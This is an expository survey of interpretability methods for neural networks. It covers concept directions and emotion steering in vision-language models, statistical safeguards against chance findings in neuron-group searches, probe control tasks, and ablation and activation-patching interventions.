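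Zhang and colleagues arrange the sets of inputs that groups can pick out in a lattice, ordered by which contains which. The overlap of two sets in the lattice is always in it too, but their difference may not be. The inputs that activate feature 1 but not feature 2 therefore needn't match the set picked out by any group, so one shouldn't assume that "feature 1 minus feature 2" is another feature.

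The lattice also provides a test for a trained autoencoder. The test starts with all the features that every tiger picture activates, then collects every input that activates all of those features. If these inputs are all tigers, the features can pick out tigers exactly. If a lion is among them, no group of features that every tiger picture activates can exclude that lion.

Small groups of features provide many more possible descriptions than single features do. Ten features give ten descriptions when used singly and another 45 when used in pairs, though some of these may match the same inputs or none at all.

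The experiments used artificial points in two dimensions, image vectors from DINOv3, which is trained on images alone, and text vectors for Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops. None used a vision-language model. The theorems apply to any ReLU autoencoder, including one trained on a vision-language model, but they show only that suitable features could exist, not that training will find them.

### Two sets of directions for "bicycle"

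A generative model already has a large supply of directions with names, because it scores every word in its vocabulary before it answers. Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, used these to describe concepts in the middle layers of Qwen3-VL-8B. They measured how a small change at a given layer affects the final layer and averaged this over many inputs, which gives a matrix J. If u is the vector the model uses to score a word, the word's direction at the earlier layer is

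Jᵀu / ‖Jᵀu‖

Moving the activations in this direction raises the word's estimated score faster than moving them the same distance in any other.

The word "bicycle" has one such direction, but a picture of a bicycle may also bring the activations closer to the directions for "bike" or "wheel". Huang and Wang therefore used two methods to build a set of directions for each concept.

The first way collects word forms. It starts with "bicycle" and adds versions with different capitalization or spacing, then "bike", "bicycles" and translations, and finally the first pieces of words that the model splits, such as "b".

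The second way is a greedy reconstruction, which takes the activations for a picture of a bicycle, subtracts the average activations for other concepts under the same question, and tries to rebuild the difference from word directions. Each step adds the word whose direction best matches what is still missing, then recalculates all the weights, none of which can be negative. With a limit of 15 words, the set includes "bicycle", "bike" and "road". Raising the limit to 25 adds "riders" and "handle", and raising it to 35 adds "gravel" and "fork".

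On photographs and national flags, the largest word-form sets contained more of the model's ten highest-scoring words, while the greedy sets rebuilt the activations much better. The greedy set for a Canadian flag shows why the two measures differ. These are its five largest weights:

| Word or word piece | Weight in the reconstruction | Rank among the model's scored words |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 42.1 | 1 |
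| Canadian | 40.7 | 7 |
| maple | 22.6 | 116 |
| .c | 13.4 | 865 |
| bc | 10.1 | 7,376 |

A list of the highest-scoring words would leave out "maple", although it has over half the weight of "Canada". The last two entries are harder to interpret, and a reader might be tempted to drop them for the same reason Goh and colleagues dropped bigram neurons from CLIP's emotion equations.

The sets also differed when Huang and Wang used them to change the model's answers. They replaced the part of the activations that lies along the chosen directions with the same part from a run on another country's flag. When the question asked which country the flag represents, the directions for the two countries' names were enough to change nearly every answer. When it asked for the capital, greedy sets with five directions per country still changed nearly every answer. The broadest word-form sets, with about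 eight per country, changed fewer than half. The researchers had excluded the capitals' names from the greedy sets, so those sets couldn't include the answer.

This is good evidence that the model uses information about a country that the country's names don't capture, but it doesn't show that every word in a greedy set is part of the concept. Greedy selection picks directions that reproduce as much of the activations as possible, so replacing them copies more of the other run's activations, and copying all of those changed every answer. The selection also starts from a particular picture, so "road" and "gravel" might partly describe the background, although Huang and Wang suggest that a bicycle on a blank background may produce such words too.

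These sets also don't contain everything the model can use. Huang and Wang replaced the flag with a plain grey image and inserted the country components from the original run. With 35 directions, this restored about 85% of the correct capitals. But removing the same components from the original run also made the answer wrong in only 15% of cases, so the model could often find the capital from what remained.

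### Emotion directions from stories and faces

Another way to get a direction is to average the activations for labelled examples. Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, did this for anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise in three models: Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL3.5-8B and Ministral-3-8B. They used seven sources of examples:

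- three collections of stories, each written by a different language model
- two collections of real faces, AffectNet and RAF-DB
- artificial portraits
- artificial scenes meant to evoke an emotion

For each model and source, they averaged the activations for an emotion at about two thirds of the model's depth and subtracted the average over all six emotions. They then removed the main directions along which neutral examples vary and scaled the result to length one. Subtracting the average makes the "anger" direction depend on which other emotions are on the list, as in CLIP's emotion equations. Unlike those equations, the direction has thousands of coordinates, so it can't be read as a short sum like "grumpy + success".

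Within each model, the cosine between the story direction and the image direction for the same emotion averaged only 0.15 to 0.31 (an angle of 72 to 81 degrees), depending on the sources. These cosines are still well above those expected for random directions, which are almost exactly at right angles in a space with thousands of dimensions. Directions from different story collections were more similar, with cosines of 0.60 to 0.71.

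Xing and colleagues also tested whether the six story directions are arranged like the six image directions by looking for a rotation that aligns the two sets. A rotation fitted to all six pairs gave cosines of 0.89 to 0.98, but this means little because fitting to random directions instead of the image directions still gave 0.86. A better test fits the rotation to five emotions and measures the cosine for the sixth. In this test, random directions gave cosines of about zero, while the image directions gave 0.29 to 0.53, except for those from RAF-DB, which gave 0.08 to 0.21.

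Xing and colleagues tested whether the directions affect answers by adding one direction, scaled to half the average length of the activations, to every image token while the model processed a face. They then asked the model how the person felt. The table shows results for AffectNet faces that the models had already classified correctly. In each cell, the first number is the change in the log-probability of the added emotion, and the second is the average change for the other five.

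| Model | Direction from images | Direction from stories | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | +4.96 / −1.43 | +4.77 / −1.09 | +0.19 / +0.24 |
| InternVL3.5 | +2.19 / −0.52 | +1.88 / −0.36 | +0.11 / +0.11 |
| Ministral-3 | +1.29 / −0.19 | +1.20 / −0.23 | +0.02 / −0.02 |

A rise of 4.96 multiplies a probability by about 140. The random directions had the same length, so the size of the disturbance doesn't explain the effect. The effect is also fairly specific. In Qwen3-VL, adding an emotion changed the predicted emotion for 47% of RAF-DB faces but the predicted gender for only 2%.

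The story directions work nearly as well as the image directions, which is surprising given how little they overlap. In Qwen3-VL their average cosine is 0.25, so adding a story direction at strength 0.5 moves the activations only about 0.125 along the image direction. Adding the image direction at strength 0.1 raised the log-probability by 1.66, so the overlap alone would explain a rise of perhaps 2, but the observed rise was 4.77. Quite different directions seem able to steer the model toward the same emotion, which makes it hard to call any one of them the model's "anger" direction.

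Directions from one model also don't work in another without adjustment. Ministral-3's emotion directions have a cosine of about zero with Qwen3-VL's, and adding them to Qwen3-VL did almost nothing. Xing and colleagues ran both models on 3,000 ordinary ImageNet pictures and found the rotation that best aligned Ministral-3's activations with Qwen3-VL's. After this rotation, Ministral-3's image directions raised the matching emotion in Qwen3-VL by 3.33. The rotation used no emotion labels, so the two models must arrange emotions in a partly similar way even though their coordinates differ.

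### How the source changes the relations among emotions

Xing and colleagues compared these arrangements using representational similarity analysis (RSA). For each set of directions, they calculated the distance between the two emotions in each of the 15 pairs that six emotions form, as one minus the cosine between their directions, and ranked the pairs from closest to furthest apart. The RSA score is the correlation between two such rankings. For example, suppose anger is 0.4 from disgust, 0.9 from fear and 1.3 from happiness in one set, and that these distances are 0.7, 0.8 and 1.1 in another. The order is the same, so the RSA score for these three pairs would be 1. Unrelated rankings would give a score near zero.

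The median RSA was 0.95 between different models with the same source, and 0.66 between different sources with the same model. The choice of stories or pictures therefore altered the relations among the emotions more than the choice of model did.

RAF-DB accounts for much of this difference. Its median RSA with the other sources was 0.04, compared with 0.75 among the remaining six. Most sources place disgust near anger and fear near surprise, but RAF-DB places disgust nearer to happiness and fear nearer to anger. Of the 50 RAF-DB test faces closest to Qwen3-VL's disgust direction, 46% were labeled "happiness", 44% "neutral" and only 8% "disgust". With AffectNet, 80% of the closest faces were labeled "disgust".

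The RAF-DB direction can still help to distinguish disgust from five other emotions, even though the faces closest to it mostly show something else. Classifying each face by comparing Qwen3-VL's six RAF-DB directions correctly identified 60% of the disgusted faces.

Even without RAF-DB, 0.75 is well below 0.95. The comparison somewhat favours the models, because all three received the same examples whenever the source stayed the same, so any oddity in a collection would affect them all alike. InternVL3.5 also uses a language model based on Qwen3, so it is less independent of Qwen3-VL. Changing the source, however, often also meant changing from stories to pictures.

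Agreement with psychology doesn't show which source to trust. As in the two-factor analysis of CLIP's emotion words, the main axis of these directions usually matched human ratings of how pleasant an emotion is (median correlation 0.90). The second axis matched ratings of intensity less consistently. The match was best for RAF-DB (average correlation 0.89), even though its relations among the emotions were the most unusual. Each of these correlations is based on only six points. Testing more models wouldn't have revealed the problem either, because RAF-DB directions from different models agreed closely with one another, at 0.87 to 0.93.

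## Checking a group against new images and against chance

A search through thousands of neurons will nearly always find a group that fits the pictures the analyst started with. Before intervening on the model, the analyst can check with fairly little effort whether the fit is meaningful. Each check in this table can expose a different mistake.

| Check | Mistake it can expose |
|---|---|
| Score the group on images that played no part in choosing it | The group fits accidents of the original images |
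| Score it on images from another source | The group responds to a quirk of one collection, such as its backgrounds |
| Repeat the procedure on another training run or model | The group is peculiar to one network |
| Repeat the search with shuffled concept labels | The search finds a good-looking group for any labels |
| Compare the group with matched random groups | Almost any group of that size would do as well |
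| Repeat the search on rotated axes | Neurons are no better than arbitrary directions |

### New images, collections and networks

A group usually scores better on the images used to choose it than on new ones, because the search kept whatever fitted those images best. For example, when Mu and Andreas allowed formulas of up to ten concepts instead of one, the rise in overlap was highly significant (p = 2 × 10⁻⁹). But the longer search includes every one-concept formula, so if it keeps the best formula it finds, it can't do worse on the same images. Their dataset is large, so much of the rise would probably hold on new images, but only a test would show how much.

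The analyst has to set the new images aside before choosing neurons, labels or group size, and keep near-duplicates on the same side of the split. If two frames from the same film scene end up on opposite sides, a group that recognises the scene rather than the concept will pass the test.

Even a careful split can't reveal a quirk that runs through a whole collection, such as the one that placed RAF-DB's "disgust" direction nearest to happy faces. Finding such a quirk requires images from another source, and for rare concepts an image generator may be the easiest one. Kopf and colleagues compared how class neurons in four ImageNet classifiers responded to 50 generated pictures of their class and to photographs of it. The generated pictures activated the neurons slightly more, but the difference was small compared with the spread of responses. This is encouraging for concrete objects such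 as coffee mugs, but for a concept like "jealous" a generator might draw the same few stock scenes each time, which would make the test too easy.

Neuron 1330 in one network has no particular relation to neuron 1330 in another, so checking a second network means repeating the selection and matching the results by label or by response to the same images. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) retrained the image classifier AlexNet three times from different random weights. All three versions reached about 50.0% accuracy and had similar numbers of neurons matching a human concept. This supports the claim that such networks tend to form concept neurons, but it doesn't show that the same concepts appear each time, let alone that they combine into the same groups.

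### How many groups look good by chance

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis. The analysis flagged parts of the salmon's brain as responding to the emotions in the pictures, because it tested many small regions without correcting for their number and some passed by chance. The study was meant to warn about this error, but its only figure showed the uncorrected results, and according to *Go Figure* (2025) many readers misunderstood it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has the same problem and some harder ones.

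Neuron groups are especially exposed to it because there are so many of them. The layer of CLIP that Goh and colleagues mostly studied has about 2,560 neurons, which gives

2,560 × 2,559 / 2 = 3,275,520 pairs

and about 2.8 billion triples. Suppose an analyst accepts a pair as "jealous" if it meets a criterion that one random pair in 10,000 meets by chance. About 330 pairs would then qualify even if no neuron in the layer had anything to do with jealousy.

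| Group size | Possible groups | Expected to pass by chance | Expected to pass again on new images | Bonferroni threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,560 | 0.3 | 0.00003 | 1 in 51,200 |
| 2 | 3.3 million | 330 | 0.03 | 1 in 66 million |
| 3 | 2.8 billion | 280,000 | 28 | 1 in 56 billion |

An analyst can easily adopt a criterion like this without noticing. Suppose the analyst has ten pictures of jealous people and ten other pictures, and looks for two neurons whose summed activation is higher on every jealous picture than on any of the others. There are 184,756 ways to pick ten pictures out of 20, so a meaningless score has a 1 in 184,756 chance of ranking the right ten at the top. But there are so many possible groups of neurons that about 18 pairs and 15,000 triples would pass this test by luck. More would pass if the analyst also tuned the weights.

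The Bonferroni correction in the last column divides the acceptable risk of a false result by the number of groups searched. To keep the risk of even one false pair at 5%, a random pair must meet the criterion less than once in 66 million tries. With 15 pictures of each kind instead of ten, the probability of perfect separation by chance is 1 in 155 million, which is low enough for pairs. Triples would need 20 of each. An analyst who runs the search for all 72 words on a feelings wheel has to divide the acceptable risk by 72 again.

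An analyst who expects many real groups may prefer to limit the share of accepted groups that are false, which the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is designed to do. If 3,300 pairs meet the criterion and chance accounts for about 330, roughly one in ten is false, though the analyst wouldn't know which ones.

Testing the selected groups on new images is often simpler. Each of the 330 pairs that passed by chance has a one-in-10,000 chance of passing again, so the expected number of pairs left is 0.03. About 28 triples would still pass by chance, so a search over triples needs a stricter criterion or a third set of images. These are averages, and the actual numbers can vary a lot because each neuron belongs to 2,559 pairs, and a single neuron that fits by chance can make many of its pairs fit too.

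These checks address matches that arise by luck from the choice of images. If jealous people usually appear next to a couple, a neuron that responds to couples will pass the test on every new set of images, and no correction for chance will remove it.

### Shuffled labels and matched random groups

For most criteria there is no simple formula for the chance rate, but an analyst can estimate it by shuffling. The method is to reassign the labels "jealous" and "not jealous" among the pictures at random, run the entire search again, and record the best score it finds. After B shuffles, the p-value is

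p = (1 + number of shuffles whose best score is at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends this formula for shuffled labels and other comparisons, and points out that B needn't be large. If the real score beats all 20 shuffles, p is 1/21, or about 0.048. With 100 shuffles, p can be as low as 0.0099.

Each shuffle repeats the search over all 3.3 million pairs, so the p-value already accounts for the number of pairs searched. Testing each pair separately would take at least 66 million shuffles to reach the Bonferroni threshold. Each shuffled search must also repeat every choice the analyst made by looking at the data, such as the layer or group size. Otherwise, the real search will have had more chances to succeed than the shuffled ones.

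A matched random group is a weaker but useful comparison. Fan and colleagues' random neurons, for instance, identified parts of speech nearly as well as the chosen ones, so a group's accuracy alone can make it look better than it is. The random neurons should come from the same layer and be active about as often as the chosen ones. Otherwise the chosen group might win just because its neurons are active more often. The comparison also has to use new images, because the chosen group had the benefit of a search and the random groups didn't. (The same principle applies when researchers switch neurons off, as they did with random sets in LLaVA.)

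### The dispute over axes

Shuffling can show that a group of neurons tracks a concept, but any set of directions in the layer might have yielded an equally good group. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) compared single neurons with random directions. They found the images that most activated one neuron, and then the images x with the highest v · φ(x), where φ(x) is the list of a layer's activations for x and v is a random direction. In networks that read handwritten digits, the top images for one neuron shared a diagonal stroke, and the top images for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. The results for AlexNet were similar. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the meaning is in the space of activations as a whole and that single neurons have no special status.

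Bau and colleagues compared individual neurons with random combinations of neurons. They measured the overlap (IoU) between 1,197 single concepts and each of the 256 neurons in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes, much as Mu and Andreas later did with formulas. They counted a neuron as a detector for its best-matching concept if the overlap exceeded 0.04. They then multiplied the layer's activations by a random rotation matrix and repeated the count. The rotated axes matched 80% fewer distinct concepts than the original neurons.

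A rotation loses no information. If the rest of the network computes g(φ(x)), then a network that first undoes the rotation gives exactly the same answers:

g(QᵀQφ(x)) = g(φ(x))

So the network's ability to classify scenes can't explain why its neurons match concepts better than other directions do. When Bau and colleagues rotated the axes only partway, the number of matches fell gradually. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) repeated the rotation with AlexNets trained on scenes and on ImageNet, and again concluded that neurons match concepts better than other directions.

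The two findings are more compatible than the conclusions drawn from them. Szegedy and colleagues looked at a handful of top images and judged by eye whether they had something in common. When a dataset contains only ten digits, the top images for almost any direction are likely to look alike. Bau and colleagues used far more of each neuron's range of responses and required a match with a named concept. A random direction could pass the older test and fail the newer one if the images that activate it most strongly have something in common but the rest are a mixture.

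The newer test has weaknesses too. An overlap of 0.04 is a lenient threshold, and the test misses directions that respond to something not named on its list. When people checked the labels for the last layer's interpretable neurons, they judged 71% of the method's labels descriptive, compared with 91% of labels written by other people. But these faults affect neurons and rotated axes alike, and they seem unlikely to have caused an 80% drop. The counting experiment is better evidence, at least for AlexNet.

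The rotation test result for AlexNet may not carry over to every network. An AlexNet trained with batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's activations during training, was slightly more accurate (50.5%) but had considerably fewer concept detectors. Bau and colleagues suspect that the rescaling makes it easier for training to rotate the axes. Someone who groups neurons in CLIP or LLaVA should therefore run the rotation test on that model rather than cite the AlexNet result.

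A sparse linear model makes it easy to compare neurons with rotated axes. Rotation makes no difference to a classifier that can use all the neurons, because it can rotate its weights to match, but a classifier limited to three inputs per class can't do this. One could rotate CLIP's activations, fit the same sparse model, and see whether three rotated axes per class classify ImageNet photographs as well as three neurons do. If they did, the short lists of neurons would show only that CLIP's activations contain a lot of information.

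Beating random axes is still a modest achievement. Pach and colleagues found that features learned by sparse autoencoders were more selective than CLIP's neurons, so the neurons are probably not the best axes available. Some newer results also make random directions look surprisingly good. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on two language models with part of each autoencoder fixed or nearly fixed at random values. In one version, the features' directions stayed at their random starting values. In another, they could move only slightly. In a third, the weights that determine which inputs activate each feature were random instead.

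| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the activations explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well automatic labels predict a feature's activity | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Recognising concepts from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing facts by changing features | 0.72 | 0.73 |

This only partly supports the 2013 conclusion. The partly random autoencoders still learned a good deal. An autoencoder with fixed directions learns when to use each one, and in the smaller language model it had 73,728 to choose from. But the scores are nearly as high as for trained features, so a high score isn't enough to show that training has found the model's own directions.

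Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial data made from 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others. Three of the four types recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions while explaining 71% of the variance, and the fourth recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered directions were among the most common. If the same happens with images, features for rare concepts are the least trustworthy when an analyst puts together a group.

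### Control tasks for fitted classifiers

A classifier fitted to activations might do well because it learned the task itself, using the activations mainly to tell the inputs apart. Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a way to measure this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Their real task was to identify each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an older language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random and kept it the same wherever the word appeared, so "cat" might always be a verb. Because the tags are random, a classifier can succeed only by recognising the word and memorising its tag.

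Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

| Classifier | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three classifiers look equally good on the real task alone, but the control task shows that the large network could have reached its score largely by memorising. Using fewer hidden units or fewer training sentences helped, while dropout, a common way to reduce overfitting, didn't reliably help. The control task also affected the comparison of layers. ELMo's first layer was slightly more accurate than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because individual words are easier to recognise in the first layer.

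An analyst can apply this idea to a sparse linear model over neurons by comparing a real category with a random one. ImageNet's 1,000 classes include 59 kinds of bird, so the analyst could fit a sparse model to recognise birds, then draw 59 classes at random and fit a model with the same number of neurons to recognise those. If three neurons pick out the birds and three do little for the random category, the layer represents birds in a way that a classifier's flexibility can't explain. Swapping class names wouldn't provide a useful comparison, because calling every jay a "violin" and every violin a "jay" leaves the problem exactly as hard. A harder version of the test trains the model on 40 kinds of bird and tests it on the other 19.

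One could run a similar control on the emotion equations for CLIP by randomly labelling each word "pleasant" or "unpleasant", fitting the regression on two of the three sentence templates, and testing it on the third. With far more neurons than words, the regression might well fit each word individually and predict the random labels correctly too. High accuracy with the real labels would then be weak evidence about how CLIP represents emotions. Testing on words left out of the fitting avoids this problem.

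In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) doubt that classifiers should be penalised for memorising. They argue that the best solution to a control task is a lookup table, so choosing the most selective classifier means choosing one that is bad at memorising, even though learning a language takes plenty of it. They prefer to give the classifier a deliberately reduced version of the activations and measure how much information is lost. For English parts of speech, keeping only the word's identity and not its context lost 0.41 of 3.61 bits.

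They also point out that activations can't contain more information about a sentence than the sentence does. By the same reasoning, CLIP's neurons can't contain more information about jealousy than the pixels do. But a layer can make the information easier to use, and one measure of ease is how few neurons the classifier needs. A control task seems reasonable here because it shows how much of the ease comes from the classifier.

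Controls can also test for a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes classifiers that predict whether an internal state from a language model's step-by-step reasoning will produce the right answer when copied into another run. States from early steps succeed more often, so a classifier could do well by detecting the step. The control shuffles labels only among states from the same step, which preserves the link between step and label. All 50 classifiers outperformed their controls, with AUC higher by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other. An analyst with faces from several collections could likewise shuffle the emotion labels within each collection.

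### Comparing with an untrained network

The right baseline for a trained network may be well above random guessing, because even a network with random weights preserves much of the information in its input. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports three experiments in which linear classifiers read information from a trained language model and from 100 copies with random weights.

For the sentiment of film reviews, every layer of the trained model BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did better than the random copies. The third experiment predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. In this experiment, the copies kept the trained word vectors and had random weights elsewhere. The word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in location,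 and still explained about 38% after passing through all the random layers. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and the difference was clear by the last layer.

The other layers also contain the information. Much of it is already in the word vectors, and random layers preserve it, so the test measures what training the later layers has added. Random layers could preserve colours and edges in images in the same way. A group for "underwater" might pass every check on new photographs because it responds to blue, and an untrained copy of CLIP might contain a similar group. For LLaVA, an analyst could keep the trained image encoder and projector and randomise only the language model. If a "dog" group still appeared, the language model's training would explain little of it.

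Automatic labels can also score well in a random network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of the same models. Another language model wrote a description of each feature, then used it to judge which marked words in a text activated the feature. The scores were often similar for trained and random weights, especially in the larger models. They fell to about chance only when each word received new random numbers every time it appeared.

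Heap and colleagues measured how evenly each feature's activation was spread over different words. Features in the random models tended to respond to one or a few words at every depth, while those in the trained models responded to a wider range of words in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. A feature that fires only for "Tuesday" is easy to describe, which helps explain the random models' high scores.

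## Testing a group by intervention

A neuron group can track a concept on new pictures and beat every random group without having any effect on the model's answers. To find out whether it has one, researchers change the group's activations while the model runs. They use such experiments to support three different claims:

- The model needs the group, because it gets worse at the concept without it.
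- The group is enough, because its activity can produce the right answer without the other neurons in its layer, or on a picture that doesn't show the concept.
- The group is specific, because changing it affects this concept much more than others.

None of these implies the others. For example, a model needs its edge-detecting neurons to recognise anger, but also to recognise a bicycle.

### Removing neurons from a scene classifier

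Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, tested small groups of neurons in VGG-16, a convolutional network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They set chosen neurons in the last convolutional layer to zero, then measured how well the network could tell each kind of scene from all the others. Guessing on this test gets 50%. The four neurons that mattered most for ski resorts respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees.

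| Neurons left working in the layer | Ski resorts against other scenes | All 365 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All except the 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| All except the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The third row shows that the network needs the 20 neurons, and the fourth shows that they are nearly enough on their own, at least within this layer. Results were similar for other scenes. Removing a scene's 20 most important neurons lowered accuracy to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 instead lowered it by only 3.6 points. Bau and colleagues ranked the neurons on training photographs and measured accuracy on separate ones, so the rankings weren't fitted to the test pictures. They didn't compare the 20 with random groups here, but a random group would consist mostly of neurons from the other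 492, and removing all of those did little harm.

The evidence that the group is specific to ski resorts is weaker. Accuracy over all scenes fell by only 0.7 points, but ski resorts make up just 0.27% of the pictures, so other scenes must have lost accuracy too. An average over the other 364 classes could hide a large loss on a few snowy ones. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found that removing single neurons had little effect on overall accuracy but a significant effect on some classes. A test of specificity should therefore measure the effect on the most similar concepts separately.

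### Switching neurons on

Bau and colleagues also tested a network that generates pictures of churches. They selected the 20 neurons whose activity best matched the position of trees and set them to zero, which removed 53.3% of the tree pixels across 10,000 pictures. The buildings stayed, and the network filled in walls and windows where the trees had been. This test is stricter than the one on scenes because they chose the neurons by what they match before measuring the effect of removing them. Nearly half of the tree pixels remained, so the network can also generate trees without these neurons.

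They then set 20 "door" neurons to high values at chosen places in the picture. Doors appeared on buildings, especially where there was already a window, but almost never in the sky or on a tree. Activating the group was therefore enough to produce a door, but only where the rest of the picture allowed one.

Amplification is harder to interpret in a model that answers questions. If amplifying an "anger" group makes the model answer "anger" for every face, its accuracy on angry faces rises to 100% even though it no longer distinguishes them from other faces. The researcher therefore also has to count how often the model gives that answer for calm faces. The blank-image check that Goh and colleagues ran on CLIP's emotion equations was a small test of this kind, amplifying one neuron at a time.

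### Copying activations from one picture to another

Activation patching replaces a group's activations with those from a run on a different input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend it over setting activations to zero because the researcher can choose two inputs that differ in only one respect. For example, the inputs could be a photograph of a crying woman and an edited copy in which her face is calm. Setting a neuron's activation to zero removes everything it contributes, whereas replacing it with the activation from the calm version changes only what depends on the edit.

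There are two directions to copy in. Copying from the calm run into the crying run tests whether the model needs the group to answer "sad". Copying from the crying run into the calm run tests whether the group is enough to bring that answer back. A common measure of the second is

restoration = (s_patched − s_calm) / (s_crying − s_calm)

where s is the model's score for "sad". Restoration is 1 if the copied group does as much as the whole crying face and 0 if it does nothing.

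The two directions can give opposite results for the same neurons. Heimersheim and Nanda show this with an output that depends on two components, A and B, in one of two ways.

| The answer "sad" requires | Copying one of them from the calm run | Copying one of them from the crying run |
|---|---|---|
| Both A and B | Breaks the answer | Doesn't restore it |
| Either A or B | Doesn't break the answer | Restores it |

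A researcher who tests neurons one at a time and in only one direction can therefore miss the whole group.

Restoring the answer also doesn't show that the group computed the concept. In an invented example from the same paper, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early attention head brings in "Nobel", and a later neuron combines it with "Peace". Copying the later neuron's value restores "Prize" because that value already includes the head's contribution. A group near the end of a vision-language model could likewise restore "sad" just by passing on a result from earlier layers.

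The choice of score also affects the results. Accuracy changes only when an answer crosses a threshold, so it can hide several neurons that each contribute a little. Probabilities distort effects because adding 2 to an answer's logit, its raw score before the model converts scores to probabilities, can raise the probability by 1 point or by 40, depending on where it started. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the difference between two answers' logits, but a change that only damages the model can look like partial restoration of "sad", because the logit for "calm" starts much higher in the calm run and the damage can lower it. Reporting the two logits separately would reveal this.

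### What to put in place of the removed activations

Without a suitable pair of pictures, researchers usually set activations to zero or to an average. Suppose a neuron's activation is about 4 for calm faces and 6 for angry ones. Zero doesn't mean "no anger" for this neuron, and the later layers hardly ever receive that value, so zeroing 20 such neurons could harm the model's answers on any subject. Setting the neuron to its average of, say, 4.5 removes the difference between calm and angry faces and disturbs the model much less.

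Averages can be unnatural too. If exactly one of two neurons is always on, the pair is at (1, 0) or (0, 1), but its average might be (0.5, 0.5), which never occurs. Values copied from a real run do occur together, although *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that they may not fit the rest of the run they are copied into. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for such experiments, lists zeroing separately from the tests for necessity and sufficiency. It describes zeroing as measuring the effect of removing a component and recommends it when no contrasting pair is available.

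In *Are Emotion and Rhetoric Neurons in LLM?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that the choice of method made a large difference in Llama-3.1-8B, a text-only language model. For each emotion, they selected the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy and masked them in two ways, then tried a third method of their own. The table gives the change in accuracy.

| Mask | Happiness | Sadness | Anger | Fear | Surprise | Disgust |
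|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | +5.46 | +4.32 | +7.92 | +1.22 | −2.85 | +3.47 |
| Mean | +6.79 | −1.13 | +5.84 | +5.37 | −3.59 | +5.62 |
| Adaptive | −9.25 | −8.63 | −10.14 | −7.85 | −11.42 | −14.26 |

Zeroing supposed emotion neurons improved recognition of five emotions out of six. Zheng and colleagues suspect that other neurons took over, and that replacing activations with a mean leaves usable information behind. (Their "mean" is the average of the other neurons in the layer, which may be far from a neuron's own usual value.)

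The groups might also be poorly chosen. The paper's entropy formula uses raw firing rates, without converting them into shares that add up to one. A neuron that fires on 0.1% of tokens for every emotion then has an entropy of 0.04, while one that fires on 50% of angry tokens and 5% of the others has 1.10. The formula ranks the first neuron as far more selective, although it fires equally often for every emotion. A neuron that fires on nearly everything also gets a low value. If the researchers applied the formula as written, many of the masked neurons may have had little to do with emotion.

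The adaptive method starts from a different group, the 10% of neurons whose average activation differs most between the target emotion and other inputs. Its mask weakens these neurons instead of removing them. If accuracy on a development set hasn't fallen, the method weakens them further and tests again. Accuracy also fell on separate test data and on other datasets, so the drop isn't specific to the development set. But a procedure that keeps weakening neurons until accuracy falls will probably produce a drop for many groups. A fair comparison would apply the same procedure to random groups of the same size, and the published comparison of masks doesn't include any.

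### Neurons that take over

Redundant neurons, like those in CLIP, can hide the effect of removing one of them. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) gives a simple example from a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Removing neuron 12 or neuron 19 alone did little harm to its recognition of sixes, but removing both made it misclassify a large share of them.

In language models, some attention heads become active only when another head fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which these backup heads made up for about 70% of the loss. With that much compensation, removing a group that adds 10 to the score of the right answer would lower the score by only 3. A small loss is therefore weak evidence that a group is unimportant. It can help to remove likely substitutes together with the group, or to test whether the group restores an answer when the rest of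 the model runs on the neutral picture.

### Finding emotion neurons with edited pictures

*Interpreting and Enhancing Emotional Circuits in Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is the most complete attempt to apply these tests to emotions in a generative vision-language model. The study had five steps, and its main model was Qwen3-VL-4B.

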